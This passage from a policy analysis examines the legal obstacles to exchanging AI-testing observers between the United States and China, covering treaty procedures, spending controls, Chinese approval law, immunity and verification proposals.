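Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, but doesn't mention guardrails or a round of the Dialogue.

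Bessent also reported an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

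The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the Dialogue would take place on 27 November. No public report appears to confirm that it took place or produced anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions observers. The closest public suggestion came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the UN Security Council in September. He proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building systems for governments to verify each other's commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful, saying that September's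 limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported.

### Treaties and executive agreements in the United States

An American president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. The Senate may attach conditions, and it attached 28 to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. A treaty can override an earlier federal statute, but only if it is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation that isn't self-executing does not bind American courts until Congress legislates, and that the President could not make it binding by memorandum. A treaty that promised to admit observers "in accordance with national law" would therefore leave every statutory obstacle in place.

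A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in both houses, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. President Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Congress approves such an agreement by passing a law, so the same bill can amend any existing laws that would obstruct the observer. For example, it could authorize CAISI to show the observer a developer's confidential records and promise the developer compensation if they leak.

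The President can make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress. The United States and China have one on science and technology, dating from 1979. They extended it for five years in December 2024 but narrowed it to basic research, and the State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. The two countries would have to amend it to cover observers in AI laboratories, and a separate agreement would probably be simpler.

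An executive agreement commits powers that the President already has, such as officials' discretion over export licences, visa waivers and guests at NIST. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which upheld orders carrying out the agreement to free American hostages in Iran. Congress had given the President power over frozen Iranian property and had long tolerated presidents settling claims against other countries.

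A promise to disregard a statute has no such support. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada about potato imports because the President had skipped the procedure Congress had set for restricting imports. The Supreme Court upheld the result for a different reason and did not endorse that part of the ruling. Still, a CAISI employee would be unwise to rely on an executive agreement as a defence to a criminal charge.

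The Trade Secrets Act bars federal employees from disclosing a company's secrets without legal authority. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can provide that authority only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An executive agreement alone would probably fail the same test, so CAISI would still need the developer's consent or an act of Congress before it opened the developer's files to the observer.

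Limiting an agreement to observers could also avoid delay in the United States. A 1961 arms-control statute bars the President from committing the country to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. Exchanging observers does not limit weapons, but if the same agreement also capped military AI, the observers might have to wait for the Senate to approve the cap.

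A treaty wouldn't necessarily last longer than an executive agreement. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and when senators challenged President Jimmy Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. The advantage of going to Congress is that it can remove the legal obstacles to admitting an observer, though a later president might still not want one.

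The two governments would also find it hard to keep the arrangement secret. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of new international agreements, including important non-binding ones, every month and publish most of them. It can withhold classified parts from the public, but members of Congress would still learn of the observer.

### How Congress could use its control of spending

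Congress can stop an observer programme by refusing to fund it, without repealing any law. The Wolf Amendment already restricts NASA and the White House science office in this way. Congress has also withheld money for monitoring that a treaty allowed. Under the Open Skies Treaty, Russia and the United States flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Although the treaty remained in force, the defence act for fiscal 2019 barred the Air Force from spending money to modify the American aircraft until the President certified that he had responded to Russian violations.

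Congress could use the same tool to make an exchange fairer, by funding the Chinese observer's desk only while the Commerce Secretary certified, say every three months, that the American observer in Shanghai was getting equal access. American negotiators could not bargain this condition away, just as they could not bargain away the threat that got audit inspectors into China. But one refused document in Shanghai might end both postings before anyone had found out whether the refusal was justified.

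A spending condition usually lasts only as long as the annual law that contains it. An observer who arrived in July could face new terms in October, when the American fiscal year begins. Negotiators would therefore be wise to schedule a six-month posting within one fiscal year.

### How China approves an agreement

Under its 1990 law on concluding treaties, China can make an agreement in the name of the state, the government or a single department. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify treaties and "important agreements", which expressly include any agreement with terms that differ from Chinese law. The State Council approves some less important agreements. A department can conclude an agreement within its own field, consulting the Foreign Ministry where necessary, and then registers it with that ministry.

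A departmental agreement would be the quickest. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, could agree to host an observer at an institute it supervises. But the ministry could not waive another ministry's rules, and a state security officer in Shanghai might never have seen the agreement. Approval by the State Council would be better because it oversees the ministries of industry, commerce and state security.

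Ratification by the Standing Committee matters most if the agreement conflicts with a statute. China's constitution does not specify whether a treaty prevails over an ordinary law, so individual statutes deal with the question. The Civil Procedure Law, for example, gives priority to treaties that China has joined, except where China made a reservation. The Personal Information Protection Law allows transfers of personal information abroad on the terms that a treaty sets, and Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires officials to consider treaties when a foreign law-enforcement body asks for data.

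The State Secrets Law and the Counter-Espionage Law contain no such priority clause, so an observer relying on an agreement alone would have trouble proving that it overrode either law. Ratification would strengthen the argument, because the Standing Committee, which would ratify the agreement, also passed both laws.

The Standing Committee could also issue a formal interpretation of the Counter-Espionage Law, stating that a report sent home under an approved observer agreement is not an "illegal" provision of documents to a foreign body. Such an interpretation has the same force as the law itself, so it would bind prosecutors without changing the law's wording.

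Even if an agreement were ratified, China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 would prohibit carrying it out in a way that harmed the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. A Chinese official could cite that clause to bar an observer, much as an American official could cite a national-security exclusion.

The Communist Party would make the real decision earlier. The Foreign Relations Law gives a central Party body the job of deciding and coordinating foreign policy, and the Data Security Law gives the Party's national security leadership a similar role over data. Xi heads both bodies. The Standing Committee would be very unlikely to refuse a posting they had approved, and no ministry would sign an agreement they opposed. The published documents would protect people lower down, because a laboratory researcher cannot show a court an instruction that the Party never published.

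### What immunity would protect the observer from

An observer could have immunity as a diplomat, through an international organisation, or under a clause written for the purpose. The differences matter most if the host country accuses the observer of spying.

| Status | Crimes covered during the posting | After the posting ends |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited diplomat | All crimes under the host's law, including espionage | Official acts only |
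| Staff or expert of an international organisation | Usually only acts that are part of the job | The same acts |
| Observer under a special clause | Whatever the agreement lists | Whatever the agreement lists |

Diplomatic status gives observers the most protection. Under the Vienna Convention, the host country cannot arrest a diplomat, or prosecute one for any crime unless the sending government waives immunity. But the host can expel a diplomat without giving a reason, and the sending government can prosecute its own diplomat at home. For example, an American evaluator who broke US export law in Shanghai would have no immunity from an American court.

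For an observer to have diplomatic immunity, both governments would have to accept them as a member of an embassy's staff. A diplomatic passport or visa would not be enough. In December 2018, China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave who was working for the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental organisation. Canada argued that he still had some immunity, but China denied it and held him for more than 1,000 days. An observer whose accreditation lapsed before they left the country could face a similar dispute.

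Working for an international organisation gives less protection. In 1949 the FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN's staff in New York, while he was meeting Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee who had been collecting secret files. An American court rejected his claim to immunity because spying was not part of his UN work. It convicted him, but he was allowed to leave for the Soviet Union instead of serving his sentence. Coplon had no immunity to claim and also received a long sentence, although appeals courts later overturned her convictions.

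The two governments would also lack a suitable organisation. The American law on such immunities covers only organisations that the United States has joined under a treaty or an act of Congress, and the President must designate each one. According to Roytburg, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, but no major Western democracy belongs to it. Its observers would therefore have no immunity under the American law.

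A special immunity clause could fit the observer's job more closely. It might cover everything the observer does to collect and report the listed information, protect the observer's notes from searches, and keep applying after the observer goes home. It could leave ordinary crimes, such as drunk driving, to the local courts. Cold War missile inspectors got nearly full diplomatic protection through a treaty. In the United States, an executive agreement could rely on the same protection if the observer joined the embassy's staff, but a new kind of immunity for someone outside the embassy would be safer if backed by legislation.

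None of these protects the host's staff. Under China's Criminal Law, prosecutors can have up to 20 years to bring the most serious charges, so a researcher who answered an observer's questions in 2027 could face an investigation many years after the posting ended. An agreement should say that staff commit no offence by giving the listed information, and that this remains true if the agreement ends. The host would have to make that promise binding in its own law, since the foreign government could hardly enforce it for the researcher.

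### What proposals for verifying AI agreements say about inspectors

Researchers have written much more about how inspectors could check an AI agreement than about the laws that would keep them out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods and places inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers among those that work only with the inspected country's approval. In practice, an export office, a laboratory and a security ministry might each have to give that approval, although treating it as a single decision makes sense for comparing methods.

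*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Some use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others, such as whistleblower programmes, rely on people. Hardware checks avoid some of the problems with foreign observers because a device can report a narrow fact without a visitor reading the files. Methods that rely on people would need the most legal change. For example, a Shanghai engineer who reported a hidden training run to a foreign inspector today would risk a charge of supplying intelligence abroad.

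*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whether a country's regulation of AI meets agreed standards. National regulators would work inside companies, and the international body would check the regulators. Countries would restrict trade in AI-related goods with any that lacked certification. This arrangement would keep most foreigners out of the laboratories, but it assumes a national regulator with legal powers, whereas in the United States CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements.

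*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. A protocol might set out how to run a test or report an incident, and people can write one without using secret information.

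Their conclusion supports the Dialogue's plan to exchange testing practices more clearly than it supports an observer. Researchers can work on a verification method using a harmless model, but an observer sees real evaluations of real models, which creates the exposure that Bucknall and colleagues want to limit. The two institutes could start with joint research on a tool that hides the dangerous lines of a log and proves that nobody has changed the rest. If they built it, they could later give the observer the redacted log instead of the raw one.

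### The dispute over admitting a rival

The main American objection is that an observer would carry technology home. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. If so, teaching a Chinese official how CAISI draws out a model's hacking ability would weaken that defence.

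The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute linked to the Ministry of State Security, replies that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing model parameters (weights). The link to the ministry makes this reply more interesting, because an American's safety while working in Shanghai would depend on the ministry's consent.

CICIR is right about the weights, since an observer can confirm which model is being tested without holding a copy. The harder part of the objection is that a Chinese observer could still learn a good deal from test methods and logs. An American worried about that would want the observer to see mostly transfer records.

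Opponents in both countries can also argue that a spy could use the role of observer as cover. China could cite Iraq in the 1990s, where American intelligence used the work of UN weapons inspectors to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The inspectors had a legitimate job and many did it honestly, but their organisation was badly damaged when American newspapers revealed the eavesdropping in 1999, and the UN replaced it that year.

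Supporters can reply that both countries spy on each other's AI work anyway, and that a declared visitor with an escort and a monitored computer is easy to watch. This is a fair answer to the worry about stolen files, but a less convincing one about recruitment, because an observer who eats lunch with the staff for six months would learn which of them have debts or grievances. Short visits would lower that risk, but the observer would also learn less about how the institute normally works.

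The hardest disagreement is over who would gain more from exchanging observers. Americans can already download and test many Chinese models, while a Chinese observer at CAISI might see closed American models before their release. An American could reasonably call that a bad trade. Someone in Beijing could reply that the American observer would learn about a Chinese laboratory's chips and staff, and that Washington might use the information to tighten its export controls.

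Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Pakistan's representative similarly warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny countries technology (Roytburg).

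An exchange of observers can be worthwhile even if one side learns more than the other. Each government has to decide whether what it would learn about the other's conduct justifies what it would reveal. For now it doesn't, because neither government has publicly promised any restraint that an observer at a testing institute could verify. The "joint guardrails" might change this if they included a specific promise, such as keeping hacking exercises written for safety tests away from the teams that train models. An observer could then check for breaches, and legislators would have a concrete reason to consider changing the law.
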